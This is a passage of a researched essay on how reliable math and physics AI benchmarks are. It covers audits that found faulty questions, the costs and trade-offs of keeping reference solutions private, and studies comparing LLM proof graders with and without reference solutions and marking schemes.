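In the same study, specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, regardless of how the model had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and discarded one. GPT-5.6-Sol had at least one answer accepted in four attempts on 36 of the original questions. Only 20 questions were free of faults, so at least 16 of those 36 were faulty. An audit limited to the 14 questions on which the model had no answer accepted would have missed more than half of the faulty questions.

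These 30 faulty questions show that specialists often produce a flawed question or answer. They don't show that the same flaws survived a full written argument, because Ansari and colleagues generally use "reference solution" for the stored final answer and "worked solution" for a derivation. HLE, FrontierMath and the Leipzig collection are better evidence of whether flaws survive a written argument.

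### Which errors writing can expose

Writing a solution helps its author most with slips in the working. It is much less likely to expose a false belief, because the author will write that belief into the solution too. One question in UGPhysics, an undergraduate benchmark in the same audit, asks whether a particle on a spring with friction can ever return to its resting position faster when the friction is below the critical level, the lowest that prevents overshooting. The reference answer was wrongly given as no. Critical friction brings the particle to rest fastest without overshooting, but with less friction the particle can reach the resting position sooner and pass through it. An author who had learned the textbook rule without the condition about overshooting could write a fluent derivation of the wrong answer.

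Authors also tend to overlook assumptions that they always make. A question in CritPt, another of the audited benchmarks, asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying how to write the spins. Physicists use two conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. An author who always uses one convention would get the expected answer every time they checked their work. Another physicist who read the written solution would see the convention in its opening lines and could add it to the question.

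The audits give less direct evidence that stored solutions help other people find errors. Zhai and colleagues used rationales to look for contradictions, and a reviewer of the star question traced an error to one line. But many discoveries began when a model gave a different answer, including the last four wrong answers that authors found in Leipzig. Ansari and colleagues also chose their HLE questions this way. CritPt's official answers aren't public, so its reviewers had no solutions to consult. They still found 21 unclear or flawed problems among the 56 they examined, but they had to derive all the answers themselves.

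None of these teams compared questions that had author-written solutions with similar questions that didn't. The error rates can't replace such a comparison, because the teams selected questions differently and counted different things as faults.

| Audit | Questions examined | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Stump and colleagues | All submissions, presumably 103 | 3 questions removed and 4 answers corrected; 12 statements revised, mostly in minor ways |
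| Epoch AI | All 350 | 135 problems revised, 12 removed |
| Zhai and colleagues, HLE | All 2,500 | 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |
| Yeadon and colleagues, HLE physics | 99 that needed a short answer | 16 incorrect or impossible answers |
| Ansari and colleagues, HLE physics | 98 of 202, all with rejected responses | 86 faulty problems or answers |
| Ansari and colleagues, CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 faulty problems or answers |
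| Ansari and colleagues, CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 faulty problems |

Stump and colleagues found fewer serious faults than the other teams that examined every question, but requiring solutions is only one possible reason. Their contributors also worked with models that could already solve many of the questions, and could discuss difficulties with colleagues in the same building. FrontierMath's problem writers also had to supply solutions, and nearly half of their problems needed correction or removal.

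### The price of a solution

Few projects report what solutions cost, and none separates that cost from the cost of the rest of the question. Epoch AI advertised pay of $2,000 a month for full-time work, plus $300 to $1,000 per question depending on difficulty, and estimated that an author would earn about $10,000 a month in total. At those rates, bonuses for 300 questions would total $90,000 to $300,000. For the hardest tier, Epoch AI also paid travel stipends to mathematicians who came to a two-day meeting, each bringing a problem from their own research. The Leipzig contributors worked without pay, although the institute covered travel, accommodation and the use of the models.

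Auditing takes expert work beyond writing the solutions. Across four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues needed 446 reviews for 250 rejected responses, not counting the third reviews that settled disagreements. Fifty-four of the responses got only one review because the team didn't have enough people. For CritPt, they couldn't find enough specialists to cover 14 of the 70 problems.

### Reasons to keep solutions private

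Benchmark owners have a strong reason to hide solutions. Developers train models on text from the internet, and a model trained on a solution may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar problem. Epoch AI told its authors not to put questions or answers on any service that might store them on outside servers, such as Slack, Discord and Google Drive. If a model can search the web during a test, even a recently posted solution could affect its score.

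Who has access to reference solutions also depends on who paid for them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50, for which it was to receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI withheld those 50 solutions so that it could test models, including OpenAI's, on problems whose solutions no developer had.

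A later comparison found no clear sign that OpenAI's access to the solutions had helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 non-public problems in the lower tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the rest, which were held out. In the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but there were so few held-out problems that the test could easily have missed a modest advantage. The scores also predate the correction of the benchmark.

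Even when a problem's solution is hidden, other published work can make the problem easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one hardest-tier problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

Hidden solutions are also harder to correct. PHYBench, a physics benchmark of 500 questions, has published answers and solutions for only 100. Ansari and colleagues asked its creators for the rest but did not get them, so they limited their audit to those 100. They found 13 faulty questions, and nobody outside the project can easily check the other 400.

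The uncertainty was even larger for CritPt, whose official answers are secret. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on its 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on 56 of the same problems, using answers their own reviewers had derived and before changing any of the questions. They attribute most of the gap to the way the official evaluation works. But without the official answers, they couldn't determine how much of the gap came from errors in those answers, the official grader or their own mistakes.

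As a compromise, the Leipzig organisers published the questions without the answers in June 2026. Outsiders can now look for ambiguous wording and attempt the problems, but they can't check a derivation against the author's. Stump and colleagues still expect the collection to become easier for models for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, because many questions rely on recent papers that will soon be in the models' training data.

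## Automated graders with and without a reference solution

A language model can grade the same response with and without a reference solution, whereas a person who has read the reference can't grade the response again as if they had never seen it. Researchers can therefore compare both of the model's scores with an expert's, and several teams have done so since 2025.

### The ProofBench comparison

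Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, using ProofBench, their collection of 145 proof problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted every problem, producing 435 proofs. Five experts with national olympiad or similar experience scored the proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert scored, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Most of the proofs were poor, with average scores by competition ranging from 1.26 on the US team selection tests to 3.09 on the Putnam, a university contest.

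Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. In every condition, the grader received the problem, the proof and general instructions. It also received the reference solution, the marking scheme, both, or neither. A model had written the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts had used the same schemes. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, with the signed error in brackets.

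| Grader | No context | Solution only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
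| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without context, all six graders gave scores that were too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. The experts' scores were so low that those from R1 and GPT-4o must have been roughly twice as high.

The reference solution alone reduced every grader's error. The error of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o fell by about a fifth, but R1's fell by only 4%, which is well within the margin of error. R1's rank agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) did rise, from 0.10 to 0.29. It became better at ranking proofs of the same problem but still scored them about two and a half points too high. A reference solution shows what a complete proof looks like but doesn't specify how many points a partial proof deserves.

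The marking scheme reduced the graders' errors by 36% to 54%. This comparison somewhat overstates the scheme's benefit, because the experts had scored the proofs with the same scheme, so a grader that had it also knew how the experts divided the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the solution with a newly generated scheme instead, its scores moved further from the experts'. The scheme-only condition also doesn't show that graders can do without a reference solution, since someone had to have a solution to write the scheme.

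Adding the solution to the scheme lowered o3's error from 1.07 to 0.96 but raised the error of the other five graders. Most of these changes are too small to mean much individually. GPT-5's error rose by 0.04 and R1's by 0.06, but each grader's error has a margin of at least 0.13. With the solution added, every grader became more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This helped o3, which had been 0.38 points too harsh with the scheme alone. GPT-5 went from slightly harsh to slightly generous, and the other four had already been too generous.

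Ma and colleagues conclude that combining the solution with the scheme helps mainly the strongest grader. The signed errors suggest that o3 benefited because it was the only grader with a large harsh bias for the solution to cancel, rather than because it was the strongest. Rank agreement also supports this explanation, since adding the solution raised it for three graders and lowered it for three. It isn't clear why a solution makes graders harsher when given alone but more lenient when added to a scheme. Perhaps a grader with the full solution recognises more parts of it in a response and gives credit for them, even where the scheme gives none.

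Context also matters when a grader picks the best of several proofs. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts scored all 464. Picking the proof with the highest expert score for each problem would give an average of 4.62. Picking by the median grade from five o3 runs, each given both the reference solution and the scheme, gave 4.14. A single run with both did worse, o3 with only the solution did worse still, and o3 with no context did worst.

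### Why graders without a reference are too generous

Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme can't judge how much of the problem a proof has solved. A grader that can't solve the problem can't identify which part is hard. It may give four or five points to a long, fluent proof that establishes only the easy part, or miss that the central claim is false.

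The evidence for this is a comparison of o3's scores without context and its scores with both the solution and the scheme. In over 60% of cases, o3 gave the higher score without context. Without context, it over-scored weak proofs (expert scores of 0 to 2) by 1.7 points on average, but it scored strong proofs (expert scores of 5 to 7) 0.8 points higher when it had the context.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The analysis compares grading without context to grading with both a solution and a scheme, so it can't show how much of the 1.7 points a solution alone would have removed. One would also expect this pattern from any unsure grader that gives middling scores to everything, whatever the reason for its uncertainty.

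*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared how two frontier models and four smaller open ones judged olympiad proofs, including those in ProofBench, as correct or incorrect without a reference solution. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate.

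GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, made two kinds of mistake. In one example, it repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and approved the proof. In another, the proof skipped some necessary cases, and the model made up the missing justification, then passed the proof as though its author had included it. Since the model could fill this gap, it didn't lack the mathematical ability to notice it.

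Naik and colleagues then had an AI coding agent search for better prompts. It found twelve that together led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in nearly all of 140 flawed proofs. One prompt told the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. These prompts were too strict to use alone, and with some of them the model rejected over a third of the correct proofs. Another model, which had seen a correct proof and a marking scheme, had identified the "right" errors, and the team inspected only 15 of its 140 annotations. Still, the result suggests that small graders are often too generous because they read proofs too charitably, even when they could have found the error.

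A more direct test is whether models judge better on questions they can answer themselves. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eleven models on 21 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and school arithmetic. At first the link looked very strong. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score (a measure of how well it identified correct responses) of 91 on questions it could answer and 35 on those it could not.

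Most of that difference arose because all eleven judges tended to call responses correct. A question that the judge can answer is probably easy, so the response it is grading is probably right too. Once Lin and colleagues allowed for whether the response was right, they found only a weak correlation between answering a question correctly and judging a response to it well. When they gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average, as one would expect if judges check responses against whatever answer they are given.

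Lin and colleagues tested short answers and older models, so their result may not hold for olympiad proofs. But together with Naik and colleagues' examples, it suggests that inability to solve the problem only partly explains generous grading.

### Cheap graders with a reference solution

If a reference solution reduces the grader's work, a cheap model with a reference might grade as well as an expensive one. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* with three cheap open models and two frontier models. The proofs came from a set of 1,000 graded olympiad proofs published by Luong and colleagues. Each grader received the problem, the reference solution and a general scoring guide, but no problem-specific marking scheme. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

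The table gives results for 200 of the proofs. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a grader passes proofs that the experts passed and how often it fails proofs that they failed. Grayzel does not report balanced accuracy in the main comparison, but it can be calculated from the figures there. Rank correlation is Spearman's, calculated across all 200 proofs.

| Grader | Agreement on pass or fail | Balanced accuracy | Rank correlation | Cost |
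|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 89% | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 84% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 88% | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | 87% | 0.71 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 83% | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 50% | – | – |

GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts at least as often as the frontier models, and GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. Gemma-4-31B was measurably worse. The sample is too small to say which of the leading graders is best. Over four runs, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 88.1%, which reverses their order. By balanced accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about four points behind Opus, because it rejected more of the good proofs.

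The frontier models remained better at ranking proofs by quality. This may be partly because the scoring guide allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7, while the experts often gave partial credit in between.

According to Grayzel, the reference solution closes the accuracy gap between cheap and frontier graders. But every grader Grayzel tested had the reference, so the claim depends on a comparison with Naik and colleagues, who found a gap of about ten points when no grader had one. Their study also combined results from three sets of proofs, counted only a score of 7 as correct in two of them, and used different prompts. Prompts matter a great deal, since one strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points. The reference solution may well have closed the gap, but a proper test would need to run the same graders with and without it.

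Combining several grading prompts can also narrow the gap. Naik and colleagues built a panel from twelve calls to the same small model. Five calls used a general grading prompt, and the other seven each checked something specific, such as whether the proof applied its theorems properly. The panel accepted a proof if at least eight calls did. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, enough for some of them to match frontier models, and required no reference solution at grading time. With the cheapest models, twelve calls still cost far less than one call to a frontier model.

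### How much the answer alone contributes

A reference solution includes the reference answer, so some of its benefit may come from the answer alone. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answer helps on questions with short final answers. Its 1,000 questions cover mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each has one correct and one incorrect response, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. People checked the labels.

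The model Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the responses correctly with the reference answer and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the twelve models in this test did worse without the answer, by 5.6 to 19 percentage points. The exception was a very small model that scored below 50% either way.

These effects are large, but the task is close to the best case for a reference answer. The labels record whether the final answer is correct, so a judge with the reference answer mainly needs to recognise whether two expressions are equivalent. The set excludes proofs and doesn't test whether a judge can find a wrong step in a solution that reaches the correct answer. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, about half of the responses with correct final answers contained a wrong step.

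None of these studies compares the same grader with only the final answer and with the full solution on the same responses. The answer probably provides most of the benefit when the task is to check a number or formula. It can't explain the gains on problems that ask only for a proof, which have no final answer. Labeling steps on problems with a final answer falls between these two cases, because the grader can use the answer to detect that something went wrong but may need the solution to find where.

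### Whether stronger graders need references less

In ProofBench, the stronger graders made smaller errors without context, but still improved substantially with it. The solution and scheme together reduced o3's error by 43% and GPT-5's by 38%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o, the weakest grader under that condition. R1 had the largest reduction, at 52%. To benefit, a grader must be able to use the reference and also need it, so the benefit need not rise or fall steadily with the grader's strength.

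The same thing happens with reference answers. In the Qwen3 family, removing the answer lowered the smallest model's score by 19 points and the largest model's by about 14, so the stronger model depended on it less. In the Llama 3 family, removing the answer lowered the scores of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models by eight or nine points but barely changed the score of the smallest, which judged no better with the answer than without it.

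Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* and found that some newer graders still gain little from reference material while others gain a lot. They made 48 flawed proofs by inserting errors by hand into reference solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded each proof. The models then graded it either blind or with both the reference solution and a marking scheme.

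They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The solution and scheme raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. This is surprising, because a grader with the reference could find the error just by comparing the two texts. No model scored above 0.53 without the solution and scheme, and none reached 0.70 with them. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

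Some of the smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, graded better without a reference. Ospanov and colleagues found that such models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. In a separate test of two other small models with reasoning switched off, one was 3.2 points too generous with the solution and scheme but only 0.6 without them. The other was 3.4 points too harsh without them, so graders without a reference aren't always too lenient.

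Frontier models may gain less from a reference when they only have to decide whether a proof passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both Naik's and Grayzel's studies, and its balanced accuracy was about 88% without a reference and about 87% with one. This suggests that the reference didn't help much, although the studies differ too much to rule out some benefit.

How much a reference solution helps probably depends on how hard the problem is for the grader, not on the grader's strength in itself. As models improve, they need less help with olympiad problems, but benchmark designers respond by choosing harder ones. For problems that no one has solved, even the strongest grader has to work without a reference.

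### Judging a solution by what it teaches

For problems too hard to grade directly, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, propose testing whether a solution helps a model solve similar problems. A correct solution should contain a method that works on related questions, while a wrong one should lead the model astray or teach it nothing. The method needs several candidate solutions to the same problem, which it ranks as follows:

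1. An expert writes one or two neighbour questions. These use the same main idea as the original problem, are slightly easier if possible, and have known answers.
2. A solver model receives the original problem and one candidate solution as a worked example.
3. The solver attempts the neighbour questions many times, and a checker compares its answers with the known ones.
4. The candidate's score is the fraction of these attempts that are correct. With m neighbour questions and T attempts at each, it is the number of correct attempts divided by mT.
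5. The same steps give a score for every other candidate, and the highest score marks the likeliest solution.

Suppose the solver gets 40 of 64 attempts right after reading candidate A and 12 of 64 after reading candidate B. A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.19, so we can conclude, without checking either argument, that A is more likely to be correct.

One of the original problems asks for a number connected with the symmetry group D₈. The key is to notice that a certain sum in an algebra built from the group acts like the number 1, so squaring it changes nothing. The answer is then the number of terms in the sum, which equals the number of the group's "left cells", 11,504. One wrong candidate follows the same argument but counts the group's irreducible representations instead of its left cells and gives 170. A neighbour question asks for the same quantity for the group E₇. A solver that copied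 the wrong candidate would count irreducible representations again and miss the known answer.

Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 research-level problems written by university mathematicians. Each problem had ten candidate solutions: one by its author, and four correct and five wrong ones by models. Picking at random would find a correct solution half the time. For comparison, the same models scored each candidate directly 64 times without a reference, so that the two methods used similar amounts of computing.

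With GPT-OSS-120B, the new method's top-ranked candidate was correct 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for direct grading. The new method was also much fairer to human-written solutions, which are often terse. It scored the human-written solution above the average wrong one for 83% of problems, compared with 49% for direct grading. The advantage was largest on the problems that the solver found hardest, but it did not hold for every model and measure. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, for example, direct grading put more of the correct solutions in the top five.

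To see what direct grading had missed, the team looked at 112 wrong solutions that direct grading had scored above average and the new method had scored below average. About 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning. A solver can't learn much from an argument that skips necessary steps, even if it is polished. By the same logic, the new method could undervalue a correct solution that relies on a citation or a long computation, and overvalue a solution that uses the right method but has an error in the last line.

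The method also does worse on easy problems, because the solver gets the neighbour questions right regardless of what it has just read. On a set of contest problems, its top choice was correct 86% of the time, compared with 94% for direct grading.

The method also still needs expert references, because the neighbour questions must have reliable answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each problem with its neighbours and solutions. They also tried neighbour questions written by models, and the method still beat direct grading by a wide margin on graduate-level problems. But models had also answered those questions and decided which candidates were correct, so this result is much weaker evidence than the one from the expert-written set.

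### A panel of models for open problems

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenProblemBench*, graded attempts at problems that were still unsolved in the research literature. They collected 82 problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics, and preferred those whose proposed solutions would be comparatively easy to check. Seven AI systems each submitted one attempt at every problem, with up to 12 hours per problem.

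GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max then independently reviewed each of the 574 submissions. Each reviewer first listed what a full solution would have to establish, then checked the assumptions, the decisive steps and any calculations. It had to judge the argument as written, without supplying missing steps, a mistake Naik and colleagues saw GPT-OSS-120B make. Each verdict was solved, partly solved or unsolved, with three grades of partial progress.

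GPT-6-Astra did best according to every reviewer. The four reviewers judged that it had solved 15, 13, 9 and 9 of the 82 problems, an average of 14%. All four accepted eight of its solutions, and one to three reviewers accepted another seven. Across all seven systems, 18 problems had a submission that at least one reviewer accepted, and ten had a submission that all four accepted.

The reviewers differed more than these averages suggest. All four were also among the seven systems being graded. The published counts can be split by who made the system that wrote the submission:

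| Reviewer | "Solved" verdicts for the two OpenAI systems | "Solved" verdicts for the other five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 22 |

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, passed far fewer submissions from the other five systems than the other reviewers did. It may have favoured OpenAI models, or it may have caught errors that the other reviewers missed. The disagreement alone shows only that some of the reviewers are wrong, but someone with reference solutions could check which explanation is right.

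Agreement between reviewers does not guarantee correctness either, because they may share the same errors. For example, one of the systems, Kimi-K3, was working on a physics problem about counting flows on surfaces and checked its program against a second calculation. The two agreed, but both used the same incorrect convention. A separate mathematical identity revealed the mistake.

Li and colleagues accept that their results are model judgements and that experts still need to review them. They propose a blind review of a sample that includes unanimous passes, split verdicts and submissions that every reviewer rejected. Rejections need checking as much as passes, because an overly strict panel would discard a correct solution to an open problem without anyone noticing.

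## Turning reference solutions into marking schemes

In ProofBench, marking schemes reduced graders' errors far more than reference solutions did, although a model had written every scheme from a reference solution. Writing a scheme means deciding which steps of the solution earn points and how many each earns. Those decisions largely determine the score of a response that takes a different approach.

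### Seven points for one proof

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, mentioned in the opening section, concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

The reference solution that Ma and colleagues print assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four steps:

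1. **Reduction.** Keep only k + 1 of the roots. The product of their factors divides P, so it has the same property, and we may assume n = k + 1. Write P = (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ).
2. **Counting.** Removing one factor at a time leaves n polynomials of degree k, each with a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, so the zeros fall in only n − 2 positions. At least two of the polynomials therefore have a zero in the same position.
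3. **Neighbouring zeros.** Say these two lack the factors x + r₁ and x + r₂, and the shared position is xᵐ. Let Q be P without both factors, and let bₘ be its coefficient of xᵐ. Then r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0. Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)bₘ = 0. The roots differ, so bₘ = 0, and therefore bₘ₋₁ = 0.
4. **Lemma.** A polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients can't have only distinct real roots. But Q has only distinct real roots, which is a contradiction.

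The solution proves the lemma in two ways. One proof uses Rolle's theorem, which implies that if a polynomial's roots are all real and distinct, so are those of its derivatives. Differentiating Q until the two zero coefficients come last gives a polynomial with a double root at 0, which is impossible. The other proof uses Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of real roots by counting sign changes in the coefficients. Two neighbouring zero coefficients leave too few sign changes for all the roots to be real. For example, by this rule x³ + 1 has at most one real root, although its degree is three.

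The scheme awards 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for these steps. It also lists several deductions, as well as work that earns no points, such as checking examples or merely stating a theorem. A response loses one point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ. The total can't exceed 6 if the reduction is unjustified, 5 if the lemma is flawed, or 3 if the response stops after the counting.

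Suppose a response completes the first three steps, then tries to prove the lemma with Rolle's theorem. It shows that the derivatives have only real roots, but not that these roots are distinct. The first three steps earn 5 points and a partial proof of the lemma earns 1. But a partial proof is arguably a flawed one, in which case the limit of 5 applies, so one careful grader could give 6 and another 5. Under the stricter reading, the point for a partial proof adds nothing to the score of a response that completes everything else.

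A response that completes the first three steps and proves the lemma with Descartes' rule gets 7, because the reference solution included this second method and the scheme accepts either proof. A response could also derive the lemma from Newton's inequalities, which restrict the coefficients of polynomials with only real roots. The scheme lists only Rolle and Descartes, so a grader who applied it literally would withhold two points from a complete proof.

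### Schemes written by a model

Competitions seldom publish their marking schemes. For *MathArena*, a platform that tests models on new competitions, experts write schemes that try to imitate the competition's own, and two judges then grade each proof independently (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the schemes for their 145 problems.

They asked the model to list checkpoints, work that earns no points, and deductions, a structure based on Chen's advice to human graders. At least four of the seven points had to go to the main idea. If the solution contained more than one approach, the model had to write a separate chain of checkpoints for each, scored as in Chen's guide. It also had to treat the official solution as fully correct, so an error in the solution would carry over into the scheme and could lower the score of a correct response.

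Two experts rated trial marking schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 meant as good as an expert's own. They preferred Gemini's schemes to o3's, and both gave slightly higher ratings overall to schemes written without human examples in the prompt. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset reasonable and of high quality. If that rate applies to all 145 problems, about 22 had a scheme that didn't meet that standard.

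The experts' most serious complaint was that many trial schemes gave credit for stating a lemma or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. They also observed that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For example, one problem from the 2024 US Ersatz Math Olympiad asked for a bound. The generated schemes divided the points among the steps of the official solution, while Chen's scheme based them on the strength of the bound the contestant proved. Chen's approach gives credit for progress by any method, but whoever writes the scheme must know what a weaker result would look like, and the official solution may not include one.

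### Flexible and strict instructions

A grader's instructions can correct some of this bias. Ma and colleagues tested three versions, each with both the reference solution and the scheme:

- **Flexible:** Mathematical validity comes first and the scheme is advisory. If a response uses another valid method, the grader matches its steps to checkpoints that play the same logical role. It doesn't deduct points for a missing step that the other method doesn't need.
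- **Strict:** The grader follows the scheme as written and penalises departures from it.
- **Minimal:** The grader gets little guidance on how to use either document.

Under the flexible version, the proof by Newton's inequalities should earn both points for the lemma. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, with the signed error in brackets.

| Grader | Flexible | Strict | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
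| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.04 (+0.17) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.36 (+0.72) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.42 (+0.83) |

o3 performed best with flexible instructions, while the two weaker graders did better with strict ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong model can match an alternative derivation to the right checkpoints, whereas a weaker one gives too much credit without firmer guidance.

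The signed errors suggest a simpler explanation. Strict instructions lowered all three graders' scores by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This helped o4-mini and Gemini, which had scored too high, and hurt o3, whose scores had been almost exactly right on average. Every grader's rank agreement with the experts was also lower under strict instructions than under flexible ones, with Gemini's Kendall's tau falling from 0.53 to 0.48. The weaker graders gave lower scores but were no better at telling stronger proofs from weaker ones, so subtracting a constant from their scores under flexible instructions might have worked as well.

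These averages are weak evidence about how graders treat alternative methods, because Ma and colleagues don't report separate results for proofs that used one. Suppose three proofs in 100 use a valid alternative method and a strict grader scores each of them four points too low. This adds only 0.12 to the mean absolute error, which a small improvement on the other 97 could offset. A lower average error is therefore a poor reason to choose strict instructions for a benchmark where unusual proofs matter.

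Ospanov and colleagues compared three published grading prompts on four newer models. In single runs, the prompt from Ma and colleagues' study produced the grades closest to the experts' for all four models, including the weakest, though its lead in weighted kappa was never more than 0.05. This is mild evidence that newer graders don't need strict instructions. But the 48 proofs in the test were altered copies of reference solutions, so the test couldn't measure how any of the prompts handles an alternative method.

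The labels "strict" and "flexible" are not standard either. One of the graders in *QED-Nano* (2026), which covers training a small model to write proofs, has a prompt labelled strict. The prompt requires the grader to follow the scheme, but also to treat it as advisory and allow different techniques. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) has a plainly flexible rule for grading individual steps, which allows alternative methods, reordered steps and valid shortcuts.

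Even with flexible instructions, a grader can misapply a scheme. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which their final grader had been unreliable. In some cases, the grader withheld several checkpoints for one mistake and then applied a deduction for it as well, which could reduce a partly correct proof to zero. In others, it penalised a false start even though the response later gave a complete proof.

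Ospanov and colleagues tried to improve how the score is chosen. In their method, a model writes a justification for each score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the justifications are, focusing on the promising and uncertain ones. With Gemini 3 Pro, the method reached a weighted kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.46 for a majority vote over 16 runs of Ma and colleagues' prompt. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both methods scored 0.66. The method needs a marking scheme that closely matches the reference solution, so it is least suited to unusual proofs.

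### Several solutions to one problem

A marking scheme would cover more methods if its author started from more solutions. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where contestants and enthusiasts post their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro then carried out five steps:

1. **Group the solutions.** The model identifies two to five main ideas in each solution and groups solutions that use the same ideas in the same order. It picks one solution to represent each group.
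2. **Match the response.** It extracts the response's main ideas and finds the most similar group.
3. **Analyse the matched solution.** It explains what each main idea achieves and lists the smaller steps needed to carry it out.
4. **Allot the points.** It divides seven points among the main ideas and sets rules for partial credit.
5. **Grade the response.** It looks for errors, including contradictions with the matched solution, and applies the scheme.

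For the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, one group might pair the terms and another might use induction. A response that used induction would get a scheme that awards points for the first case and for the step from k to k + 1, not for forming 25 pairs.

Mahdavi and colleagues tried four kinds of marking scheme. The plain one follows the matched solution. A difficulty-weighted scheme gives more points to ideas that a contestant would find hard to think of. A milestone scheme gives points for what a response proves, whatever the method, so it would reward establishing a lower bound but not applying a particular inequality. The hybrid combines milestones with difficulty weights.

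Mahdavi and colleagues tested the schemes on two sets of proofs. The first came from *MathArena* and contained twelve models' responses to problems from the 2025 International and USA Mathematical Olympiads. Human judges had scored these responses from 0 to 7, and so many had scored zero that the team kept only about one in seven of those. The second set contained 90 proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad Shortlist, a pool of candidate problems for that contest. People graded these from 1 to 4, and the team converted the grades to 1, 3, 5 and 7.

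### Matched solutions and schemes compared

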